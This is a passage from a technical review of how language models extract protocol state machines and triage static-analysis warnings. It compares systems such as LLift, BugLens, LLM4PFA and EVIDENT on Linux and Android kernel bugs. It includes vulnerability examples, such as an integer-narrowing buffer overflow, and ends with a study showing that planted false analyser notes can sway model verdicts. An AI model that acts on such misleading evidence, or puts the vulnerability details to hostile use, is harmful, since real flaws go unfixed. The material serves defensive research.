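NGAP is more complex, and the researchers say its standard is ambiguous in places. About three in ten of the extracted transitions were wrong and a third of the real ones were missing, though they consider the result good enough for basic practical use. Precision was 57% in the part of NGAP that manages individual devices.

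The scoring may also hide lost conditions. SpecGPT treats two quotations, *A* and *B*, as matching if they share enough words:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|) ≥ 0.75

Overlap is the number of matching words divided by the length of the shorter quotation. If the reference condition is "the code is correct and less than five minutes old" and a model extracts only "the code is correct", all four of the model's words match and the overlap is 100%, even though the time limit is missing. Zhang and colleagues describe using a similar rule to score the final results, so some of the transitions they counted as correct may lack part of their condition. The NAS recall figures also all correspond to whole numbers out of 94 transitions, but the paper gives the size of the reference as 179 and doesn't explain the difference.

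*PSMBENCH* (Shen, Luo and colleagues) reports much lower scores on 14 RFC protocols. Nine models read each standard section by section and then merged their partial state machines. The best, DeepSeek-V3, had an F1 score of 72% for states but only 38% for transitions. Some models reported far too much. GPT-4o mini, for example, found 86% of the states, but only 22% of the states it listed were real. Cutting the text into smaller, overlapping pieces improved the results for seven protocols and worsened them for the other seven.

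These scores are not directly comparable with SpecGPT's because the prompts, protocols and matching rules differ. Shen and colleagues counted two phrases as equivalent if a language-processing program rated their similarity above 0.5. Chen and colleagues tried the same approach with a threshold of 0.6, and it still accepted "Disconnected" as a match for "Connected".

### Looking for what a standard leaves unsaid

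Even a perfect reader cannot recover a rule that the standard doesn't contain. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used models to look for such omissions. Let Δ(*s*, *m*) be the set of next states that a standard allows when message *m* arrives in state *s*. If the set has exactly one member, the standard determines the next state. An empty set is a gap, and a set with two or more members is a fork.

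The login table has a gap because it has no row for a correct password for a different account arriving while the server is waiting for a code. One server might cancel the old code, and another might switch accounts but keep the code valid. On the second server, a thief with a stolen password could start logging in to their own account, receive a code on their own phone, send the stolen password and then enter the code to get into the victim's account. If the standard explicitly allowed either behavior, it would have a fork instead of a gap.

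No authoritative state machine exists for these standards, so reviewers can't find gaps simply by looking for empty cells in one. Building one by hand takes experts a great deal of work for each procedure, and the quarterly revisions would soon make it out of date. If a model extracted the state machine instead, any transition it missed would look like a gap in the standard.

Dang and colleagues therefore use state machines only as a local aid. Their system, SpecLens, takes one procedure at a time, such as releasing a connection, and gathers the clauses that the procedure refers to. A model then answers narrow questions: whether a message applies in a given state, what the message changes, which of two events comes first, and whether a process must eventually finish. For each possible gap or fork, the model writes out a small fragment of the state machine and two to four behaviours that the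 text would permit. An ordinary program compares these behaviours and drops the finding if nobody could observe a difference. SpecLens also designs a test to tell the behaviours apart.

Using GPT-5.4 mini, SpecLens reported 197 findings in 36 procedures from six mobile-network protocols. Two experts checked 157 of them against the text and accepted a finding if no relevant statement settled the case. Both accepted 145, both rejected two, and they disagreed on the other ten. For the remaining 40, the researchers read the code of OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, both open source, and confirmed that the two implementations handled the case differently. Adding these 40 to the 145 gives the paper's headline figure of 185 supported findings out of 197.

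The evidence for the 40 is weaker, because two programs can behave differently either when the standard doesn't specify what to do or when one has a bug. The experts' 92% acceptance rate is the better measure of how often SpecLens was right about the text.

The researchers also tested the two implementations using findings from three models, and the two behaved differently in 60 cases. In one case, the network's core tells a base station to end some of a phone's data sessions, but one of the sessions listed is no longer active. OpenAirInterface skips that entry and ends the others. srsRAN rejects the whole command and disconnects the phone. An attacker who could insert one false session number into the command could therefore cut the phone off.

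Narrow questions remained necessary with newer models. Dang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 whole specifications and let them choose their own methods. Of the models' 530 findings, 244 (46%) were real gaps or forks. Another 185 mistook deliberate freedom in the standard for an oversight, and 30 concerned matters that the standard leaves to another document. In four procedures, the two models together fully recovered only 14 of the 36 issues that SpecLens had found. This comparison favours SpecLens because its own findings are the answer key, so the two models get no credit for issues it missed.

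No complete list of the gaps exists, so nobody knows how many SpecLens missed. Only 5 to 17% of the reported gaps appeared in all three models' output, which suggests that one run misses many. SpecLens also examines one document at a time, so it can report a gap that another document fills, and it cannot find a problem that arises only when two documents are combined.

### Checking an answer about prose

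A programmer can test a model's code by compiling and running it, but there is no such test for a state machine extracted from a prose standard. Although software can check the state machine's format, *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that there is no formal reference to compare it with, so mistakes carry over unnoticed into later analysis.

Formal verification only partly solves this. Suppose a tool checks that nobody can reach "Logged in" without a password and a code. It would catch the invented transition from section 12, but someone would still have to work out whether the flaw was in the standard or in the model's reading of it. The state machine with the missing time limit would pass, because it requires a code. To catch that error, an analyst would have to check how it handles expired codes, which means already knowing the rule that the model left out.

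Running real implementations also helps, because a difference in how two of them respond to the same message is a reason to check the standard. Identical responses don't rule out a problem, since both implementations may be wrong or may have filled the same gap in the standard in the same way.

Experts can correct errors before verification begins. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) proposes that a language model first write a structured summary of who sends what, where each value comes from and what the protocol should guarantee. A person then corrects the summary, starting with the entries the model is least confident about, before the system generates a formal model. This makes errors easier to see, but an expert who checks only the low-confidence entries could miss a condition that the model confidently left out.

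Experts also have to judge whether an omission was deliberate, and sometimes only the standard's own authors know. Pawagi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, to search 20 RFCs about the internet's naming system for contradictions and omissions. It produced 281 reports, which a second pass by the same model cut to 137. Two of the researchers then checked these against the RFCs, earlier drafts and mailing-list discussions, and rejected 106, more than three quarters. When the paper appeared, the RFCs' authors had responded to eight of the remaining 31. Three became official corrections, and the authors agreed that the text could be clearer in two more. For the other three, they explained what they had meant and did not consider the text a problem.

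Ramachandran and colleagues avoid automatic extraction. In their audits of 5G software, people who know the standards decide which procedures matter most and which messages an attacker could send. They also maintain a catalogue of 17 recurring coding mistakes, which Claude Opus models use to search the code. In one program, this approach found a flaw that let a fake base station crash a central part of the network in 6.2 seconds with a two-byte input. The researchers could confirm the flaw by running the program.

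## How does incremental prompting raise precision?

Incremental prompting splits an analysis into a sequence of smaller questions, each using earlier answers or newly supplied code. It makes the model work out what would have to be true for a reported fault to happen. Many false alarms depend on conditions that can't all hold at once, so this reasoning exposes them. In several tests it has removed most of an analyser's false alarms. But some versions also filter out many real faults, and the same procedure can work well with one model and badly with another.

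### One warning in six steps

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, introduced LLift, an early system of this kind that uses GPT-4. It examines warnings that code in the Linux kernel may read a variable before giving it a value. The warnings come from a conventional analyser called UBITect. One of them concerns code that reads the four numbers of an internet address, which in simplified form looks like this:

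```c
unsigned int a, b, c, d;
if (sscanf(str, "%u.%u.%u.%u", &a, &b, &c, &d) >= 4) {
    use(a, b, c, d);
}
```

The library function `sscanf` reads numbers from a piece of text, stores them in the variables and returns how many it stored. If the text contains only two numbers, `c` and `d` get no value. But the program uses the variables only if `sscanf` returned at least 4, so the warning is false. UBITect's fast first stage ignores that condition. Its slower second stage, which explores every path through the code, ran out of time in a loop inside `sscanf`.

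LLift handles the warning as follows:

1. The model identifies the call that should give the variables their values, which is `sscanf`.
2. It finds the condition that must hold before the program uses them: the result is at least 4.
3. A second conversation begins with only the call and the condition. If the model needs to see a function's code, it names the function in a fixed format, and LLift fetches the definition from the kernel's source. GPT-4 already knows `sscanf`, so it requests nothing.
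4. The model summarises what the call does when the condition holds. Here, all four variables certainly receive a value.
5. It rechecks its answer against a list of properties that a correct answer should have. (It also does this at the end of the first conversation.)
6. LLift dismisses the warning only if every variable certainly receives a value. If there is any doubt, it keeps the warning.

LLift repeats the whole process and takes a majority vote.

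A similar warning turned out to be a real bug. The kernel function `p9pdu_readf` works much like `sscanf`, but the code that called it never checked its result. GPT-4 did not know this function, so it requested the definition. The definition showed that the function can stop early without storing anything, and LLift kept the warning.

The condition from the second step makes the later questions much easier because the model can ignore every path on which the program would never use the variable. Li and colleagues examined a set of false alarms and estimate that this kind of reasoning can eliminate over 70% of them.

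### What LLift found in the Linux kernel

UBITect produced about 140,000 warnings and left 53,000 undecided. Li and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 undecided warnings. Of these, 182 had no initialising call to analyse, so LLift examined the other 818. It reported 26 as bugs, and 13 of those were real and previously unknown, a precision of 50%. If those 13 were the only real bugs among the 818 warnings, the precision before LLift filtered them was 1.6%.

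The researchers also checked 300 of the warnings that LLift had dismissed and found no real bugs among them. LLift detected all 52 bugs that UBITect had already confirmed, but those were easy cases in which the program used the variable unconditionally. The sample of 300 could also have missed a few bugs. If six of the roughly 790 dismissed warnings had been real bugs, a random sample of 300 would have missed all six about 6% of the time.

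### Separating the steps from the extra code

Li and colleagues tested parts of the method on 40 of the warnings, 13 of them real:

| Method | Real bugs reported (of 13) | False alarms reported (of 27) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One simple question | 2 | 15 | 12% |
| Reasoning about the condition | 5 | 14 | 26% |
| Condition, functions on request | 6 | 22 | 21% |
| Condition, functions, rechecking | 11 | 22 | 33% |
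| Condition, functions, separate conversations | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Everything | 13 | 2 | 87% |

Letting the model request more code did not help by itself. The model found one more real bug but raised eight more false alarms, and in the conversations it often failed to keep track of the condition. Splitting the work into separate conversations removed most of the false alarms, while rechecking recovered real bugs. The full method was also more repeatable, giving the right answer in both of its first two runs on 29 of the 40 warnings, compared with 10 for the simple question.

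The perfect recall in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the test probably contained only bugs that the full method was already known to find. Its 13 real bugs came from the same random sample in which LLift had found exactly 13. Real bugs were also far more common in this test than in the original sample, which helps explain why precision was 87% in the test and 50% in the sample.

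### A procedure written by a person

LLift gives the model a series of questions but lets it work out most of the answers in its own way. *E&V* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) has a person specify the analysis in more detail as pseudo-code, a simplified program meant for human readers, which the model works through one step at a time. The researchers used this method to identify which function caused a crash in the Linux kernel.

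In one case, the kernel crashed when the function `trylock_buffer` tried to use a null pointer, `bh`. Under the pseudo-code's rules, the model traces a variable that was passed in as a parameter back to the calling function. This led from `trylock_buffer` to `lock_buffer` and then to `alloc_branch`, where `bh` was the result of another call. The rules treat such a result as a stopping point, so the system identified `alloc_branch` as the faulty function, which is where the developers made their fix.

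Ordinary software checks the output of each step. The answer must be complete and of a permitted kind. It must also agree with the source code, so any line the model quotes must exist and contain the variable in question. If an answer fails, the model repeats the step at a higher temperature, up to ten times.

On 170 crashes, GPT-4 blamed the right function in 28% of cases without these checks and 81% with them. The scoring was generous because it also accepted a function if the fix was in a related one, such as another function in the same file. The fix was in the blamed function itself in only 38% of cases. The checks used 46% of all tokens. This system locates the cause of a known crash and has no warnings to dismiss, so it has no rate of wrongly dismissed faults.

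### How errors compound, and what rechecking changes

Errors compound over the steps of a procedure as they do along a data flow. If the errors are independent, a model that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time gets all five right only 77% of the time. Splitting a question therefore helps only if the smaller questions are much easier. A model that would answer the whole question correctly 80% of the time has to answer each of five smaller ones correctly almost 96% of the time to do as well.

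Rechecking can reduce this loss, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose that a step is right with probability *p*, and that rechecking corrects a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of the right ones. The chance that a step ends up right is then:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The table shows the effect on five steps that each start at 95%:

| Rechecking | Each step right | All five right |
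| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 77% |
| Corrects half of the wrong answers, spoils none | 97.5% | 88% |
| Corrects half, spoils 1% of the right ones | 96.6% | 84% |
| Corrects half, spoils 5% of the right ones | 92.8% | 69% |

There are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a recheck that corrects half of the errors still adds more errors than it removes if it makes more than about 2.6% of the right answers wrong.

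Software that compares an answer with the source code should rarely reject a correct one. In the 90 crashes that Hao and colleagues' system got right only because of the checks, the model carried out 546 steps and broke a rule in 139 of them, about one in four. Each case took about six steps, so few of these analyses could have succeeded without the checks. This error rate is higher than normal because the sample includes only cases that needed the checks. The checks can also miss errors, such as when a quoted line exists and contains the right variable but is still the wrong line.

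A model that rechecks its own work can look for errors of meaning, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the first mistake. Hao and colleagues found self-checking too unreliable for their task, whereas it clearly helped LLift. LLift's recheck gave the model specific properties to look for instead of a general question about whether the answer was right.

The effect of an error also depends on what the system does when it is unsure. LLift keeps a warning unless the model is certain, so many mistakes only cause extra false alarms. A system is riskier if it dismisses a warning as soon as any one step seems to rule it out. If each of five steps has a 3% chance of wrongly ruling out a real fault, the system will dismiss about 14% of real faults.

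### When looking for safety checks hides real bugs

Li and Pei (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, introduced BugLens, which examines warnings about tainted data in the Linux kernel. One of their examples is a safety check that works only some of the time, which in essence does this:

```c
int limit_index(int enabled, int index) {
    if (enabled && index > MAX_INDEX)
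        return MAX_INDEX;
    return index;
}
```

This function is meant to keep a number within an array's bounds, but it does nothing if `enabled` is off. Models often classify code as safe because it contains a check, as they did with the escaping in Responsive Lightbox.

BugLens postpones this judgment. In the first stage, the model assumes that an attacker can set the value to anything and that no check works, then decides whether any harm could follow. This removes warnings about harmless code, such as timer comparisons that still work when a number overflows. In the second stage, the model answers four questions:

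1. What must be true for the program to reach the dangerous operation?
2. Which checks does the value pass through on the way?
3. When does each check work, and which values does it let through?
4. Can a harmful value still reach the operation?

BugLens gives the model detailed guidance with worked examples and lets it request more code. With OpenAI's o3-mini and a majority vote, it cut 251 warnings to 33 without dismissing any of the 24 known real bugs, which raised precision from 10% to about 72%.

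Human reviewers in an earlier study had wrongly dismissed four of those 24 bugs. Li and Pei found them by examining the warnings that BugLens kept. They would have missed any real bug that both the reviewers and BugLens dismissed, so the true recall may be below 100%.

They also tried six models on 120 warnings about the kernel's sound drivers, 22 of which were real bugs. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many real bugs the system wrongly dismissed, and the second is how many false alarms it kept.

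| Model | One simple question | Steps without the detailed guidance | Full design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 18 / 7 | 10 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| o1 | 18 / 6 | 8 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 / 23 | 7 / 7 | 1 / 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 / 42 | 10 / 6 | 4 / 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 / 24 | 14 / 4 | 12 / 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 / 51 | 17 / 2 | 13 / 2 |

The full design gave every model higher precision than the simple question. For Claude, precision rose from 29% to 82%, but recall fell from 95% to 41%. Without the guidance, the steps made four of the six models dismiss more real bugs. Li and Pei suggest that asking a model to look for checks makes it overconfident once it finds one. Adding the guidance reduced wrong dismissals for all six models, though not by enough for Claude and Gemini.

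The first stage was much safer. With o3-mini, it removed 60 of the 98 false alarms and no real bugs. Without the assumption that no check works, the six models dismissed between 2 and 12 of the 22 real bugs at this stage. With it, four models dismissed none, GPT-4.1 dismissed one and DeepSeek R1 dismissed four.

The headline result for o3-mini is probably optimistic. Li and Pei chose it as their main model because it did best in this comparison, and 22 of the 24 real bugs in the main test came from the same sound drivers. All six models are now old. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a later paper in the series, argues that a model should only prepare the code for a conventional analysis, which then decides whether the reported error can be ruled out.

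### Putting the guidance in one prompt

ZeroFalse, the October 2025 system for triaging CodeQL's warnings, puts all its guidance in a single prompt. The prompt contains the path from source to sink, 10 to 20 rules about the type of flaw, and a short checklist for reaching a verdict. The rules describe risky patterns, safe ones, and operations that people often mistake for sanitisers.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested incremental prompting on 58 warnings from seven open-source Java projects, 23 of them real. The counts of dismissed real flaws given here are derived from their reported percentages. GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real flaws, which raised precision from 40% to 88%. The small open model gpt-oss-20b dismissed 33 false alarms and reached slightly higher precision (90%), but it also dismissed five of the 23 real flaws (22%). Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed no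 real flaws but only eight false alarms.

The researchers compared this prompt with a simpler one that left out the path, the rules and the checklist. On the open-source projects, the full prompt raised GPT-5's F1 score for identifying false alarms from 62% to 96%. Nine of the ten models improved, but Gemini's score fell from 62% to 37%.

The full prompt adds code, knowledge and a procedure all at once, so this comparison can't show which of them helped. Much of the improvement on the open-source projects may have come from supplying the right code, because the simple prompt there included just five lines on either side of each step in the path. In a second test, on a suite of short Java programs, even the simple prompt included the whole file, and GPT-5's score rose only from 76% to 81%.

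### Whole paths or one function at a time

Two other systems, LLM4SA and LLM4PFA, differ mainly in how much code the model examines at once. LLM4SA (2024) gives the model a warning and all the functions on the path from source to sink, then asks for a verdict in a single step. LLM4PFA, which Du, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), examines the path one function at a time.

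For each function, ordinary software picks out the conditions that decide whether the program can continue along the path. The model then works out the possible values of the variables in those conditions, requesting other functions if it needs them. It also translates the conditions into formulas, and a program called a constraint solver checks whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the system dismisses the warning. Otherwise, it carries the conditions over to the next function.

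In one case, CodeQL falsely warned that the Linux kernel might use a null pointer. Earlier in the code, two variables become true only if the pointer is not null, and the kernel uses the pointer only if both are true. The error would require the pointer to be both null and not null, so the solver can rule it out.

In its original test on 364 warnings from Linux and two other open-source projects, LLM4PFA dismissed 72 to 96% of the false alarms, but also three of the 45 real bugs (7%). LLM4SA's developers had also reported good results, with 81% precision and 94% recall.

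Both systems dismissed more real faults in the January 2026 study of warnings from Tencent's own analyser. Du and colleagues ran the systems with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer models, and compared the results with those from simpler prompts. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Method | Precision | Real faults dismissed | False alarms dismissed |
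| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt | 26–29% | 16–38% | 26–52% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 28–29% | 6–24% | 24–40% |
| Description of the type of fault | 27–41% | 13–46% | 52–65% |
| Worked examples | 26–46% | 17–41% | 43–72% |
| LLM4SA | 63–85% | 14–35% | 84–96% |
| LLM4PFA | 83–93% | 12–25% | 94–98% |

LLM4PFA judged 93 to 94% of the warnings correctly, the best accuracy of any method. But about three quarters of the warnings were false, so a system that dismissed everything would score 76%. LLM4PFA wrongly dismissed between 13 and 26 of the 105 real faults, depending on the model, so its recall with all four models was below the 90% minimum that Du and colleagues say companies expect.

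Telling a model to reason step by step raised precision by at most 3 percentage points. The researchers suspect the models had already learned to do this in training. The largest improvement came with LLM4SA, which supplies much more code but does not divide up the analysis. LLM4PFA improved precision further with all four models. Compared with LLM4SA, it dismissed fewer real faults with Claude and Qwen, about as many with DeepSeek, and more with GPT-4o (25% of them, up from 16%).

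Dividing up the path did not solve the hardest cases. The warnings that every method misjudged involved functions with, on average, about 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than functions in the whole collection.

The study also reports that the models' written explanations cut the time a person needs to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. It does not explain how the researchers measured this, so the figure is weak evidence of how much time reviewers would save.

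More rounds of reasoning do not necessarily help either. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four collections of warnings they had labelled themselves, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The best F1 scores for identifying false alarms ranged from 52% to 96%, depending on the collection. Having models debate a warning, or taking the most common answer from several attempts, usually did not improve the results. Neither technique gives the model any code or facts that it didn't already have.

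### Which guidance stronger models still need

In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Zorz (2026) interviews Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub whose team divides audits into small tasks for AI agents. Stöckli says that earlier models needed more prompting for the same task, while too many instructions can now limit a model's creativity. His team tests prompts against each other and discards any added instruction that shows no benefit. The best places to divide the work also vary between models.

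Stöckli gives no measurements, but several of the results above fit his account. Telling the models in the Tencent study to reason step by step helped them little, and the full BugLens procedure made two capable models miss more real bugs than a simple question did. Much weaker models can instead have trouble following a procedure. When Li and colleagues tried LLift with GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in 2023, both struggled with the divided task, and Bard tended to answer immediately instead of requesting code. The researchers had to drop most of the method for those two models.

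SpecLens's results on protocol standards suggest the opposite. By asking narrow questions, it found many omissions that stronger models missed when they chose their own methods. But in many of their false reports, the stronger models mistook choices that the standards deliberately left open for oversights, so they may have needed a clearer definition of a fault more than a procedure for finding one.

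A threat model can supply this kind of definition. It describes what a program is for, where outsiders can reach it and what an attacker might do. GitHub's agents start by listing a program's components, entry points and user actions, and they record what the developers intended for most of them. Stöckli gives the example of a library function that runs commands. That may be the library's purpose, so running commands is a vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function. The team rarely discards the agents' threat models but sometimes adds information from other sources.

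Instructions about scope can also supply facts missing from the code, such as which optional settings a customer has turned on. This might have helped with Responsive Lightbox, whose flaw depends on such a setting, though nobody tested that. A stronger model can reason better about such facts, but it can't deduce them from the source code.

Naming the type of vulnerability in the prompt takes little effort and generally helped in the WordPress tests. In the Tencent study, describing the type of fault raised precision by 8 to 15 percentage points for three of the four models, but did not help GPT-4o. However, the model may then pay less attention to other kinds of flaw.

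None of these experiments compares a threat model, a scope, a vulnerability type and a procedure on the same late-2026 model. The case for detailed procedures is the least certain, because their effect has varied widely between models. A team that changes its model should retest its procedure on known bugs and count how many the model dismisses. If Li and Pei had measured only precision, their full design would have looked like a great improvement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model dismissed 13 of the 22 real bugs.

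## Should the model decide whether a warning is false?

A model's verdict is a reasonable guide to which warnings to read first, but a weak reason to discard one. In a direct comparison, systems that let GPT-5.5 decide which warnings were false discarded 28% to 45% of the real bugs along with the false alarms. Having the model only prepare the code and letting a conventional analyser decide lost no known bugs but left more false alarms. The analyser can also judge only some kinds of fault.

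### One execution or every execution

A warning is real if at least one run of the program ends in the reported error. It is false only if no run does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* puts this formally. An error state is a pair (*ℓ*, *φ*), where *ℓ* is a line of the program and *φ* is a condition that would be an error there, such as an index beyond the end of an array. Then:

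- the warning is real if some execution reaches *ℓ* while *φ* holds
- the warning is false if no execution reaches *ℓ* while *φ* holds

One working example is enough to show that a warning is real, no matter how it was found. To show that a warning is false, the model has to account for every input, every caller and every earlier state of the program. An explanation that overlooks one of these is wrong, but it can read just like a correct one. Even an agent that can open any file in the project may still fail to open the relevant one, or to use what it reads there.

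The paper's main example comes from an Android audio driver. In simplified form:

```c
int items[16];
int n;
if (input->value[0] > 16)
    return -EINVAL;
n = input->value[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input->value[i];
```

The array has 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15. The check appears to keep `n` at 16 or below, so the loop should stop at element 15. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers both dismissed the warning.

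They were wrong because of a declaration in another file. It makes `value[0]` a signed 64-bit number, while `n` has only 32 bits. Suppose an attacker sends −(2³² − 17), which is −4,294,967,279. A negative number is not greater than 16, so it passes the check. Storing it in `n` keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here has the same effect as adding 2³²:

−(2³² − 17) + 2³² = 17

The loop now writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end of the array. If the attacker sends −(2³² − 100) instead, `n` becomes 100 and the loop overwrites 84 places beyond the array. The program does check the value before using it, but that does not rule out the error.

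### How EVIDENT divides the work

EVIDENT, the system that the paper introduced in June 2026 and later revised, uses Eva, a sound analyser for C in the Frama-C toolset, instead of the model to decide whether a warning is false. For each variable, Eva tracks a set of possible values that includes every value the variable could really have, rather than trying inputs one at a time. In the audio driver, the input could start as any 64-bit number. After the check, it could be anything up to 16, and after the narrowing, `n` could be any 32-bit number. The index might therefore exceed 15, so Eva keeps the alarm.

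Running Eva on a whole driver from its start-up code is impractical, because it would have to explore a huge number of kernel states before it reached the suspicious line. It needs an analysis harness, a small program that sets up just enough of the surroundings and then calls the code in question. Writing one requires knowledge of how the kernel connects its parts, and this is the model's job:

1. A conventional detector supplies a warning with its source, path, sink and reported error.
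2. The model looks up definitions in the kernel's source and chooses a function on the reported path at which to start. Starting close to the sink is easier, but it skips any checks in the earlier functions. The harness then lets in inputs that the real program would reject, which can preserve a false alarm but cannot hide a bug.
3. The model writes the harness. It creates the necessary objects, connects them and calls the chosen function. It must give each numeric input every value that its C type allows.
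4. Software compiles and checks the harness. If something fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a limit.
5. Eva analyses the accepted harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva proves that the error cannot occur. If Eva can't rule it out or doesn't finish, the warning stays.

A proof about the harness says something about the real program only if:

error reachable in the program ⟹ error reachable in the harness

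A model can break this condition without meaning to. For the audio driver, it might limit the input to between 0 and 16 because the check seems to require that. Eva would then correctly prove that the harness is safe, but the harness would no longer contain the attack. EVIDENT therefore applies three checks, each of which caught a mistake of this kind in practice:

| Check | Mistake in a harness | Why Eva's result would mislead |
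| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs keep their full range | The model allowed every value of an index, then added its own bounds check before calling the driver | The dangerous values never reach the driver |
| Eva reaches the sink | The model built an object with fields missing, so the driver read past its end | Eva stops early and never examines the sink |
| Eva follows the reported path | The model left a function pointer empty, so the program took a fallback route | Eva reaches the sink but skips code on the way |

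### Fewer dismissals, no lost bugs

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs. They compared it with two systems in which the model decides whether a warning is false: BugLens, the step-by-step triage method from the previous paper in the series, and OpenAI's Codex agent, which could search the full kernel source. They switched off BugLens's assessment of security impact, because any error that can occur counted as a bug in this test. They also ran a second version of Codex that was told to be especially careful not to dismiss real bugs. The test used GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced.

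| Model | System | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) | Warnings judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to be careful | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
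| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |

With the three stronger models, BugLens judged more warnings correctly than EVIDENT. But 80% of the warnings were false, so a program that dismissed all of them would have been right more often than any system in the table. Du and colleagues point out that LineVul, an older detector, dismissed every warning in the Tencent study.

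A weaker model made EVIDENT less useful but not less safe. GPT-5.4 mini often failed to produce an acceptable harness, which left 47 warnings without a result, and EVIDENT kept them all. In one case, the same model did worse with BugLens, where it had to decide for itself whether the warning was false. The warning concerned a loop that wrote to arrays. One named constant limited the loop count and another set the array size, and both are 18, so the loop stayed within the arrays. The model noted that it needed to compare the constants but never looked them up, so BugLens kept the warning. With EVIDENT, the model only had to build the harness, and Eva used the real values and removed the false alarm.

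The June version of the paper reports that GPT-5.5 did recognise the narrowing bug in the audio driver, both as Codex and through BugLens. It missed other bugs, often because it relied on a check that applied only in some states or some versions of the code.

### Which part of the design protects the bugs

The researchers also tested altered versions of EVIDENT, all using GPT-5.5. When the model could choose the input values and nothing checked the harness, the system removed 116 false alarms but also dismissed nine real bugs. In eight of the nine, the model had made an input's range too narrow. When the model had to use full ranges, still without checks, the system dismissed only one real bug. Adding the checks back prevented that error too.

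In another variant, the harness and Eva's analysis stayed the same, but GPT-5.5 received Eva's results and made the final decision. The model removed 98 false alarms, four fewer than Eva, and missed four bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases, it was wrong about how C handles integers. In the fourth, it overruled Eva's alarm because it judged the operation safe.

The model's contribution was still essential. The June version included a variant that used fixed rules to build the harness, so the model did little except write it out. This variant lost no bugs, but 80 of 126 warnings ended without a result because the rules could not recreate enough of the kernel's state.

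### What zero losses can establish

EVIDENT kept all 40 bugs, which is good evidence that its loss rate is low, but not that it is zero. If it lost 7% of bugs on average, it would still keep all 40 about 5% of the time. Also, 39 of the 40 bugs came from one of the two detectors that supplied the warnings, so the result for the other detector rests on a single bug.

The three checks do not prove that a harness preserves the error. For example, they would miss a harness that lets each of two inputs take every value but wrongly makes one depend on the other. EVIDENT also relies on simplified versions of some kernel functions, which could hide a bug if they omit the behaviour that causes it. It does not handle race conditions or errors that depend on complicated linked data structures.

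In the June version, EVIDENT kept 28 false alarms after a completed analysis. In 16 of these, Eva lacked a fact that connects two values, such as a pointer and the length of the data it points to. In the other 12, the harness did not specify part of the kernel's state precisely enough. Some of these alarms would go away if someone wrote better models of the kernel.

### Models check alarms more than assurances

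Many systems compromise by showing the analyser's findings to the model and letting it decide. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond when such evidence is wrong. They wrote an analyser that produces short notes about risky operations in C and C++ functions. Some notes are assurances, such as "this index is checked before use", and others are alarms, such as "nothing guarantees that this index is positive". They gave models the same function with different notes, some true and some invented. One invented assurance cited a check on line 12, which contained only `return -1;`.

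The study used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul and 11 model configurations from four companies, for 16,572 reviews. It mainly compares false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes differs.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points for the two configurations tested, a gain that chance could explain. False assurances reduced the share of 83 vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat detected from 75% with true notes to 64%. False alarms unexpectedly raised the share of repaired functions that the model correctly classified as safe from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

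Raw accuracy can hide this pattern, because a model that already flags almost everything can't flag much more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts in its own direction:

*A* = [*P*(safe | false assurance) − *P*(safe | true notes)] − [*P*(vulnerable | false alarm) − *P*(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. *A* is zero if models follow both kinds of false note equally. The researchers chose this measure after seeing results from four configurations, then fixed their hypothesis and tested it on seven new models. *A* averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced detection for four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. One model, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions, and neither kind of false note affected how often it did so.

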